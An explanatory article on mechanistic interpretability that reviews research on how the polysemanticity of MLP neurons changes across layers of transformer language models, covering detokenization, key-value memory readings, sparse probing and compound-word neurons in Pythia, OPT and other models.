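# How the polysemanticity of MLP neurons changes with layer depth in transformer language models

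## What is an MLP neuron, and when is it polysemantic?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. At each token position the model holds a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Much of the revising happens in the neurons, which are small units in the model's MLP blocks. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text. Others respond to several things that seem unrelated, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Since 2022, researchers have reported that the proportion of polysemantic neurons changes between a model's first layers and its last.

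### From tokens to neurons

The residual stream is the list of numbers at a token position. In Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, it has 512 entries in the smallest model and 4,096 in the one with 6.9 billion parameters. Each layer contains an attention block, which copies information from other token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks take the residual stream as input and add their output to it, so the stream at any depth contains the sum of all earlier layers' outputs.

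The MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the effect of one MLP block as

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{fc}\right) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one position and $\ell$ is the layer. The function $\gamma$ normalises the stream, and training sets the matrices $W$ and the biases $b$. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each number by itself. In Pythia it is GELU, a curve that flattens most negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The term $\sigma(\ldots)$ is a long vector, and each of its entries is the activation of one MLP neuron. Pythia has four neurons per layer for every entry of the residual stream, which comes to 12,288 neurons in the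 smallest model and 524,288 in the 6.9-billion one.

For a single neuron $i$ the equation splits into two steps:

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i), \qquad \text{neuron } i \text{ adds } a_i v_i$$

The vector $w_i$, a row of $W_{fc}$, holds the neuron's input weights, which determine which states of the residual stream activate it. The neuron's output vector $v_i$, a column of $W_{\text{proj}}$, is scaled by the activation and added to the residual stream. (Researchers who treat the MLP block as a key-value memory call $w_i$ the key and $v_i$ the value.) The two vectors need not be similar. Suppose the residual stream encodes whether the previous token was "Eiffel" ($x = 1$) and whether the current one is "Tower" ($y = 1$), an example adapted from Gurnee and colleagues. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, has activation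 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Its output vector could then represent "is in Paris", which someone could not discover by looking only at the texts that activate the neuron.

Many newer models use gated neurons instead. Without biases, and with $x$ for the normalised residual stream, the two designs compare as follows:

$$\text{GELU neuron adds}\quad \text{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$
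$$\text{SwiGLU neuron adds}\quad \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

A strong activation of a GELU neuron is always positive. In a SwiGLU neuron, which Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen models use, only the gate factor passes through Swish, a curve much like GELU, and the other factor, $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$, can take any value. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that when the gate is open and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative too, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream.

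A gated neuron might mark one thing with positive activations and an unrelated thing with negative ones, which complicates any count of its meanings. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each end of a neuron separately as a "pole". Such a neuron would then count as two clean poles, but it would be polysemantic if counted as a whole.

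### Why look at single neurons at all

A layer's activations form a vector in a high-dimensional space. For the residual stream, there is little reason to care about that vector's individual coordinates, because no coordinate system is special there. If two matrices are applied in succession, $BAx$, we can insert a rotation $R$ and its inverse between them to get $(BR^{-1})(RA)x$. The output is identical, but the coordinates of the intermediate vector have changed.

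The nonlinearity in the MLP block removes this freedom. Applying $\sigma$ to each coordinate and then rotating does not, in general, give the same result as rotating first, so the coordinates in which $\sigma$ operates differ from all others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for its directions. Two features that share a neuron pass through the same nonlinearity, and each can distort the other's signal. This encourages features to align with the basis but does not guarantee that they will.

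Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the incentive has any visible effect in language models, using 21 compound words such as "social security". They compared the fifty best single neurons in a layer with the fifty best from a set of random combinations of neurons, judging each by how well it distinguished the compound from phrases that share only one of its words. The single neurons did better, so neurons are not just an arbitrary way to divide up a layer, even if features do not map onto them one to one.

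### One meaning or several

Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" to mean an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "is Python code". They concede that the field has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues instead treat a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and they grant that this definition is slightly circular.

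Given some list of features, a monosemantic neuron activates for only one of them, and a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. A neuron that activates for dice and for poetry is polysemantic, while one that activates for knives, forks and spoons is faceted, meaning that its triggers differ but share a theme, in this case cutlery. One test for polysemanticity is to collect texts that strongly activate a neuron, cluster them by the residual stream just before the MLP block, and check whether the clusters have a common theme. A person has to judge whether they do, and Gurnee and colleagues call the distinction currently subjective.

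A neuron can be wrongly judged polysemantic or wrongly judged monosemantic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, note that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once someone understands the computation behind them. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" during training, and ended up also detecting "do it yourself". No single string of letters appears in all of these triggers, but they are connected by how the neuron developed during training.

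How strictly "unrelated" is defined may also affect some layers more than others. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had people grade neurons as interpretable or not. A neuron passed if one rule or category covered at least 80% of its strongest activations, and "any phrase relating to music" counted as a category. A neuron that responds to a broad topic can pass such a test easily. A neuron that activates for a dozen specific two-word phrases has no single category to cover them, however orderly its behaviour. If early-layer neurons respond mostly to phrases and middle-layer neurons mostly to topics, the grading rule could account for part of any difference between those layers.

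### Polysemanticity without superposition

Discussions of polysemantic neurons often conflate polysemanticity, distributed representation and superposition. Polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron. Distributed representation is a property of a single feature, which the model encodes as a combination of several neurons. Superposition is a property of a whole layer or vector space that represents more features than it has dimensions. Studying one neuron can be enough to demonstrate polysemanticity, but demonstrating superposition requires counting the features.

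Two neurons and two features are enough to separate the ideas. Let $A$ be the strength of "is French" and $B$ the strength of "is about cooking", and let the activations be

$$a_1 = 2A + B, \qquad a_2 = A + 2B$$

Both neurons activate for both French and cooking, so both are polysemantic, and each feature is distributed over the pair. The features lie at an angle to the neurons, but they are not in superposition, because there are as many neurons as features and the next layer can recover each feature exactly: $A = (2a_1 - a_2)/3$ and $B = (2a_2 - a_1)/3$. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, illustrates the same possibility with features in a rotated basis.

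If a layer of $n$ neurons responds to far more than $n$ features, some neurons must respond to more than one. But each feature need not be spread across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each encode one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. A text is rarely both, so a separate signal for the kind of text would be enough to tell which feature a neuron had detected.

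A layer full of polysemantic neurons is compatible with superposition but doesn't prove it. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation of polysemanticity. On their account, a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and a network can use them if it tolerates some interference, the error that arises when features overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like this happens in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that grow related offshoots. Polysemanticity could change with depth whichever of these views is right.

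### The claimed trend

The idea that neurons do different jobs at different depths came from *Softmax Linear Units*. Elhage and colleagues changed their models' nonlinearity in a way that made neurons easier to interpret, then browsed the neurons of models with 16 to 64 layers. Many early neurons seemed to combine raw tokens into words and phrases, which the researchers called detokenization. One activated on "ing" when it followed "Trend", in effect marking the word "Trending". Late neurons often seemed to do the reverse, retokenization, turning concepts back into tokens for output. One in the last layer activated on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", as needed to spell out "stragglers" in pieces. The middle layers had more abstract neurons, such as one for numbers that count people. The researchers called this layout very preliminary, and they had not looked at ordinary models for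 comparison.

Using evidence from Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues argued that polysemanticity varies with depth. In early layers, they argued, each neuron responds to many unrelated n-grams (sequences of adjacent tokens), and features share neurons substantially more in the first quarter of the MLP blocks than in the rest. In middle layers, properties of a whole passage, such as being in French or being Go code, seem to have dedicated neurons. They added that nobody can yet prove a neuron is monosemantic, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

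A late-layer neuron that activates on "st" and promotes "rag" looks highly specific, but researchers disagree about whether most late neurons are like that or whether features mix again near the output. It is also hard to determine what a late neuron does. When a model writes "Eiffel Tower" token by token, a neuron that promotes the next token may be spelling out a concept the model already represents, or it may be responding to the first tokens and continuing a familiar string.

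Busigin and Pinter (2026) give causal evidence for detokenization in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They split words that normally form one token into two, for example "po" and "or", and measured how closely the model's late representation of the split word matched that of the intact one. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity for successful splits was about 0.95. It fell to 0.78 when they set the output of the second layer's MLP block to zero at the word's last position, but stayed above 0.93 when they did the same past the fourth layer. Across twelve models, detokenization took place in the first 6 to 30% of layers. Because the intervention zeroes a block's entire output, it doesn't show how many unrelated words each neuron helps detokenize.

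### Comparing depths across models

Percentages are necessary because layer numbers do not carry over from one model to another. Pythia 70M has 6 layers and Pythia 6.9B has 32, so the sixth layer is the end of one model and less than a fifth of the way through the other. Relative depth, a layer's position divided by the total number of layers, puts them on one scale. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, used it to compare GPT-2 models of 12 to 48 layers. (Papers usually number layers from zero, so "layer 6" is the seventh.)

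Two layers at the same relative depth, such as 15%, may be at different stages of detokenization in different models. The first quarter of a 32-layer model is eight layers, but in a six-layer model it is one and a half. Pythia also runs attention and MLP in parallel within each layer, so its first MLP block has access only to the current token and cannot detect phrases. Almost all of Pythia 70M's early phrase detection would therefore have to happen in its second layer. Busigin and Pinter also found that the number of layers detokenization takes depends on how a model encodes word order. It took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encoding, which rotates attention vectors according to position, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

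### What activates a neuron and what it writes

Most claims about depth rest on the texts that activate a neuron, but examining what the neuron contributes once active can give a different answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the twenty-ninth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". It does so with negative activations, which add the reverse of its output vector. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name. This neuron is polysemantic by its inputs but has a single function by its output, so conclusions about late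 layers, where the next token is near, can depend on whether a researcher examined inputs or outputs.

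## What kinds of text activate neurons at each depth?

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) surveyed the texts that activate neurons in every layer of a small language model. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as a particular last word, while neurons in the upper layers mostly responded to topics. These results describe the kind of feature a neuron detects, but the survey was not designed to test whether that also indicates how many unrelated features share the neuron.

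### The MLP block as a memory

A key-value memory is a store that is searched by similarity. Each entry has a key and a value. The memory compares a query $x$ with every key and returns a blend of the values, in which the best-matching entries have the most weight:

$$\text{memory}(x) = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(x \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x \cdot k_j)}$$

Without its biases, an MLP block has nearly the same form:

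$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The query is now the normalised residual stream, the keys are the neurons' input weights, and the values are their output vectors. Geva and colleagues call each activation $f(x \cdot k_i)$ a memory coefficient. This differs from the memory above only in that the coefficients need not sum to one, so one neuron's strong activation does not reduce another's.

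Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the preceding text and that its value encodes the tokens likely to come next. In their illustration, a key matches texts that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its value assigns most of the probability to "while".

This view treats every neuron as a separate entry. In a rival reading, which *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces to Meng and colleagues, the key is the layer's entire vector of activations, and the output matrix maps it to a value. A single neuron is then one coordinate of a key, so there is no particular reason for it to have a meaning of its own.

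### What the trigger texts had in common

The model in the survey has 16 layers, 247 million parameters and 4,096 neurons per layer. It was trained on WikiText-103, which contains more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer, or 160 of the model's 65,536. They split the training text into sentences and computed each sampled neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence ("The", "The cat", "The cat slept"). They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations as that neuron's trigger examples.

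Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in the prefixes, with one student assigned to each neuron. A pattern had to occur in at least three of the neuron's 25 prefixes, and one prefix could show several patterns. The students labelled a pattern "shallow" if the prefixes shared wording and "semantic" if they shared a topic.

They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, 65 to 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. Some of the published examples are:

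| Layer | What the trigger texts share | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The last word is "substitutes" | Shallow |
| 6 | Military subject, last word "base" or "bases" | Shallow and semantic |
| 10 | Someone or something is part of a group | Semantic |
| 13 | The text ends with a time range | Semantic |
| 16 | Television shows | Semantic |

A second test needed no human judgement. The researchers took 100 random neurons per layer and the 50 strongest triggers of each, deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured the change in activation. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers. We would expect this if lower-layer neurons depend on the exact final word. Because the test covered 1,600 neurons, it is better evidence for the shift than the students' labels.

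### From trigger text to next token

Geva and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by how strongly a neuron promotes each token. They did this by multiplying the neuron's output vector by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly.

In layers 1 to 10, the token a neuron's output vector favoured almost never matched the token that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. From layer 11 the agreement rate climbed quickly, reaching 3.5%, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A random pick from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would match 0.0004% of the time, though this is a weak baseline because real next tokens are often common words. The match is clearer among the 100 output vectors that gave their top token the highest probability, 97 of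 which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted token followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest triggers. One neuron in layer 15 favoured "part", which followed 92% of its triggers, including a text that breaks off after "owing in large". The rise in agreement fits the stages that Lad and colleagues later proposed, in which a model first builds semantic features and then converts them into candidate next tokens.

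The near-zero agreement in the lower layers is harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues suggested that these layers may use a different coordinate system from the output matrix, which would make the ranking meaningless there. Early neurons may also do something other than promote the next token. In 12 models with gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze found that input weights and output vectors tend to point in similar directions in the early and middle layers and in opposite directions near the end. An early neuron whose input weights and output vector are aligned strengthens what it has detected, and its output vector need not resemble the next token.

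Yet next-token information can appear very early in a larger model. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the largest model, a neuron in layer 1 activates on forms of the word "title", promotes "holder" and suppresses "title". More than 80% of the neurons that detect particular tokens suppress those tokens. This seems to conflict with the strengthening that Gerstner and Schütze found in early layers, but the two studies examined different models and neurons, and the 80% figure covers only token detectors.

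A single neuron rarely determines the prediction. In the 16-layer model, a typical prefix activated 10 to 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the top token in the layer's combined output was not the top token for any of its neurons. When at least one neuron had the same top token as the layer, that token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

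The layers' outputs accumulate in the residual stream. In about a third of the examples, the model's final prediction was already the top-ranked token in the stream in the bottom few layers, and this share grew rapidly from layer 10 on. When an MLP block changed the top-ranked token, the new one was usually a compromise, different from both the previous top token and the token that the block's own output ranked highest.

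### Concepts in the output vectors

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, dropped the requirement that an output vector match the next token. They asked instead whether the tokens it promotes have anything in common. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output vector $v_i$, and $e_w$ is the output matrix's vector for token $w$, then adding the neuron's contribution changes the probability of $w$ as follows:

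$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p_{\text{old}}(w)\,\exp(a_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ is fixed once training ends, so it can be computed without running any text through the model. The activation only scales the product, reversing its sign when the activation is negative.

Graduate students looked for concepts among the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of ten output vectors per layer, in the same 16-layer model and in the 12-layer GPT-2. A concept had to cover at least four of the 30 tokens. For example, one GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Depending on the layer, 40 to 70% of the tokens belonged to a concept in the 16-layer model, and 20 to 65% did in GPT-2. The average was 55% in the 16-layer model, compared with 23% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2, it was 37%, compared with 16% for random vectors.

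Most of the concepts were semantic, and the students found them at every depth. A lower-layer neuron may therefore respond to wording but produce output related to meaning. The most active neurons' effect on the leading candidate token did change with depth. They mainly pushed it up until the last few layers, where some pushed it down strongly.

The students found 1.5 concepts per vector in the 16-layer model and 1.1 in GPT-2, compared with 3.6 patterns per neuron in the earlier survey. The thresholds for counting a pattern (three of 25 prefixes) and a concept (four of 30 tokens) were similar. The difference might suggest that neurons are more mixed in what they detect than in what they write, but the neurons were sampled separately, and whole phrases can resemble one another in more ways than isolated tokens can. The researchers also thought the students had missed concepts, since many tokens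 were rare words or fragments.

In one fully annotated vector, from layer 6, a single token determines whether the count is one concept or two unrelated ones. Of the vector's 30 tokens, 24 concern position or direction, such as "front", "aft" and "north". The student listed naming as a second concept based on three tokens, "Name", "name" and "surname", but the instructions required at least four.

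### Semantic does not mean monosemantic

Suppose one neuron activates on texts ending in "base", "bases" or "camp", and another activates on television schedules and on Roman law. A student following the 2020 instructions would label the first neuron's patterns shallow and the second's semantic. Only the second neuron is polysemantic, because its triggers are unrelated while the first neuron's are closely related. Polysemanticity could therefore rise, fall or stay the same as patterns shift from shallow to semantic across layers.

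The students recorded how many patterns each neuron had and of what type, but not whether the patterns were related. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron covers all 16 layers, so it doesn't show whether the number changes with depth. The one neuron whose annotations appear in full is also hard to classify. It is in layer 5, and 21 of its 25 trigger prefixes end in "press". The student listed two patterns, the word itself (shallow) and the news media (semantic). The prefixes include players pressing buttons, press conferences and a wrestling hold called a Gorilla press, so the neuron could be counted as having one feature based on spelling or at least three based on meaning. Three prefixes fitted neither pattern. Two of them end in "switched", but a pattern needed at least three prefixes to count.

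The depths do not match well either. Gurnee and colleagues found the extra sharing of neurons in the first quarter of the MLP blocks, which would be layers 1 to 4 in a 16-layer model, but shallow patterns dominated up to layer 9, more than halfway through. The comparison is loose because the models differ. If both results carry over, layers 5 to 9 contain neurons that detect wording but are not shared especially heavily.

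The survey also covered only ten neurons per layer. If six of the ten fit a description, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 26% to 88%, so the overall shift is much more certain than the figure for any one layer. Only one student judged each neuron, so there is no way to estimate how often two students would agree. The students also saw only 25 top examples for each neuron. If a tenth of a layer's neurons are active on a typical token, the average neuron is active on about ten million tokens of the training text, and the top 25 can be a misleading sample of those.

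There was also no comparison with random directions. The minimum of three prefixes guards against coincidences among randomly drawn sentences, but the sentences that score highest along any direction in the residual stream, even a random one, may resemble one another. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) give some reason to worry about this in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They had a language model describe neurons from a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and then use the descriptions to pick out texts that activate those neurons. The average score was 0.71 for the trained neurons and 0.68 for neurons with random weights.

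### The same questions in newer models

The shift from wording to meaning also appears in models of program code. In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) applied the trigger-example method to two models with 32 layers and 2.7 billion parameters each. In the Python model Codegen-Mono, a neuron in layer 1 responded to the word "frame", while one in layer 14 responded to both mathematical functions and a comment containing an equation. The shift had no sharp boundary, though, since a neuron as early as layer 8 of the other model, Polycoder, seemed to respond to Java errors and exceptions in general. Haider and colleagues chose neurons by searching their triggers for particular libraries and programming constructs, so their examples can't be used to estimate how common each kind of neuron is in each layer.

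They also reported polysemantic neurons in layers 18, 29 and 30, well inside the semantic part of the model. The triggers they printed for the layer-29 neuron are a line that reads data from a buffer, a test class declaration and a comment on image dimensions. Their layer-18 example is less convincing. They called its triggers unrelated because one concerns labels, another angles and another bytes, but all three lines appear to convert data into arrays.

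Later work gives less support to the 2020 finding that every neuron has a recognisable pattern. Ye and colleagues examined 50 random neurons in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, about halfway through the model, using the ten texts that activated each neuron most strongly. They classed six neurons as superficial, eight as conceptual and 36 as having no clear pattern. Their model is larger than the one studied in 2020 and has gated neurons, but the rule for identifying a pattern also differed. In 2020, three similar prefixes out of 25 were enough, whereas Ye and colleagues' single annotator, one of the paper's authors, judged each neuron's texts as a whole. I think the change of rule explains much of the gap, although nobody has applied both rules to the same neurons.

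Some late neurons fit neither of the students' labels. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 17 that activates on plural nouns across languages, and one in layer 29 that activates just before forms of the verb "be". The layer 29 neuron fits neither label because its activations share an upcoming word, rather than a topic or a recurring piece of wording in the preceding text.

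In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) revise the idea that a neuron has one key and one value. Their method searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions that score a few tokens very strongly and most others hardly at all, which they call vocabulary channels. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, they removed one channel at a time from a neuron's gate weights. Removing the channel that best matched a text pushed the neuron's activation on that text towards zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. This shows that a single neuron can have several separable triggers. The number of channels doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has, because the researchers chose to run 50 searches per vector and some channels may be related.

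They also tracked how sharply weight vectors single out a few tokens during the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. This sharpness became concentrated in the middle and final layers, much as agreement with the next token had in the 2020 survey. As before, the low values in early layers could mean that the neurons mix more features or that the output vocabulary is a poor way to read them.

Voita and colleagues searched for neurons that detect particular tokens by counting every activation on more than five million tokens of text, rather than using top examples or vocabulary rankings. They could do this because OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it responded to at most five tokens, activated at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared, and had at least 95% of its activations on those tokens. The 66-billion-parameter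 model has 5,351 such neurons, all in the lower half of the network, and most respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". These neurons are shallow and, by any ordinary standard, monosemantic, but they make up under 1% of the roughly 1.2 million neurons in that half. Many of the others never activated, more than 70% in some layers, and some responded to a token's position regardless of the text, which the key-value view does not explain.

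## Do early-layer neurons each respond to many unrelated word sequences?

In the Pythia models, many early-layer neurons respond to many unrelated word sequences. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that detect phrases such as "social security" and found some that seemed to do so almost perfectly. When they ran more text through the models, the same neurons activated on a huge variety of other phrases. But in Meta's OPT models, Voita and colleagues found early layers in which many neurons never activate and others respond to a single word. Each search could find only certain kinds of neuron, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

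### How sparse probing works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. It receives the activations of one layer at a token and predicts whether the token has some feature, such as being in a French text. An ordinary linear probe can draw on thousands of neurons, so its success reveals little about any one of them. A sparse probe can use only a set $S$ of at most $k$ neurons:

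$$\text{predict "present" if}\quad b + \sum_{j \in S} c_j a_j > 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and training sets the weights $c_j$ and the constant $b$. With $k = 1$, the probe is a threshold on a single neuron's activation.

Choosing the set is difficult because even a layer of Pythia 70M, with 2,048 neurons, has 1.4 billion possible sets of three. The simplest shortcut is to calculate how much higher each neuron's average activation is on tokens with the feature than on tokens without it, and keep the $k$ neurons with the largest difference. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with four other methods, one of which can find a provably best set given enough time.

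They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it detects):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The experiments covered seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 features, including natural and programming languages, parts of speech, LaTeX markup, facts about people, and compound words. With the best layer chosen each time, one neuron selected by mean difference reached an average F1 of 0.83 across models and features, and eight neurons reached 0.89. The provably optimal method did about as well, with 0.83 and 0.90. One randomly chosen neuron reached 0.57 and eight reached 0.76, so even an arbitrary neuron carries some information about most features, and a middling score is weak evidence that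 a neuron is related to the feature.

### The compound-word test

If early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, some of their neurons should activate on "security" only when "social" comes before it. An attention head can make this possible by copying information about "social" to the position of "security", where the neuron's input weights can respond to both words together.

Busigin and Pinter found that in the second layer of Llama 2 7B, attention brings in the earlier piece of a split word and the MLP block combines it with the current piece. They took pairs of artificially split words, one that the model reassembled well and one that it reassembled badly, and transplanted activations from the first into the second. When the words differed in their first piece, as with "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", transplanting the attention output alone closed 53% of the gap. When they differed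 in their second piece, the attention output closed only 1% and the MLP output closed 53%. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) lists the compound-word neurons alongside other evidence for this kind of early merging.

Gurnee and colleagues built their test from the thousand most common two-word sequences in part of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They dropped pairs in which either word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, since a probe could have detected those pairs from one word alone. From the rest, they hand-picked 21 pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "living room", "blood pressure" and "prime factors".

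The target for each compound was 2,000 passages of 24 tokens that ended in it and 8,000 that ended in a near miss. For "social security", half of the near misses shared the first word ("social media") and the rest shared the second ("national security"). The probe received only the activations at the last token. A neuron that activated on every "security" would have activated on all 2,000 positives and 4,000 near misses, for a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. A neuron that activated on every positive and only 200 near misses would have had an F1 of 0.95.

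For each compound, many individual neurons separated the phrase from its near misses almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues then examined what else activated these neurons in 300 million tokens of ordinary text. Their main example, 70M.L1.N111, is neuron 111 in layer 1 (the second layer) of the smallest model. It activates on "prime factors", "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant") and many other sequences with no apparent connection.

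The neuron had seemed to respond only to "prime factors" because every negative example in the test shared a word with that phrase. "International Coven" doesn't, so it was never tested, and activating on it didn't lower the neuron's score. Suppose a neuron activates on "prime factors" and on 99 equally common phrases that contain neither word. It could score perfectly on the test, but in ordinary text its precision as a detector of "prime factors" would be 1%, and its F1 about 0.02.

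The strongest activations would not have revealed the problem either. In a larger sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those examples would probably have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling. Geva and colleagues could have made the same mistake in their 2020 survey.

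The researchers searched for neurons that behave this way, so the test can't show what share of a layer does. They also published similar examples for neuron 0 of layer 1 in all seven models. Using the first neuron each time seems more like an arbitrary choice than a search for good cases, but seven neurons are a very small sample.

### Why the test leaves out the first layer

Pythia's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, an arrangement that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, adopted for models of every size because it makes training more efficient. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which documents an earlier model from EleutherAI, gives the formula:

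$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(x))$$

$\text{LN}_1$ and $\text{LN}_2$ are normalisation steps. The MLP block works on $x$, the residual stream before this layer's attention adds to it. In layer 0, $x$ is only the current token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token. It doesn't contain the token's position, because Pythia's rotary encoding supplies position inside the attention block. Each layer-0 neuron therefore has one fixed activation for each token in the vocabulary, whatever the surrounding text.

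The layer-0 neurons in this study can't distinguish "social security" from "national security", so Gurnee and colleagues excluded layer 0 from the analysis. These neurons might still respond to many unrelated single tokens, but the compound-word test provides no evidence either way. The study's claim that early neurons respond to many unrelated phrases therefore applies only from the second layer on.

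### How shared neurons can identify one phrase

If 70M.L1.N111 activates on hundreds of phrases, its activation alone does not tell later layers which phrase is present. Several such neurons together can, provided that their other triggers differ. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate how this works:

| Phrase ending at the current token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
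| social security | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| national security | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| social media | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| prime factors | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| living room | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

A threshold of 10 on the summed activations of neurons A, B and C separates "social security" from everything else. No threshold on a single neuron does this, because A activates more strongly on "prime factors", B on "living room" and C on "blood pressure". The model needs no separate mechanism to add the activations, because each neuron already adds its output vector to the residual stream. If all three vectors have a component in the same direction, their contributions in that direction add up.

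The method works better with more neurons. If each neuron activates on a random 1% of phrases, a wrong phrase has a one in 10,000 chance of activating two particular neurons and a one in a million chance of activating three. The method also suits phrases because only one two-token sequence can end at a given position. "Living room" and "blood pressure" can't both end at the same position, so their activations can't combine into a false signal for "social security".

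Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in a single layer that each activate on "social security" and mostly do not activate on phrases that share only one of its words. Each neuron also has unrelated triggers, some of which activate it more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in their text. They published similar plots for all 21 compounds from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

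They described this as the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. The plots show that a sum of a few shared neurons contains the information, but not that later layers use the sum. Also, a layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons and about 92 billion possible sets of three, so some sets might distinguish a given phrase by luck.

Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons scored better than random mixtures of neurons in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, averaging over five random sets of mixtures. This reduces that worry, at least for single neurons. Usually one to five neurons stood out for each phrase, but the rest of the top 50 still scored well, so many neurons seem to carry some signal for it.

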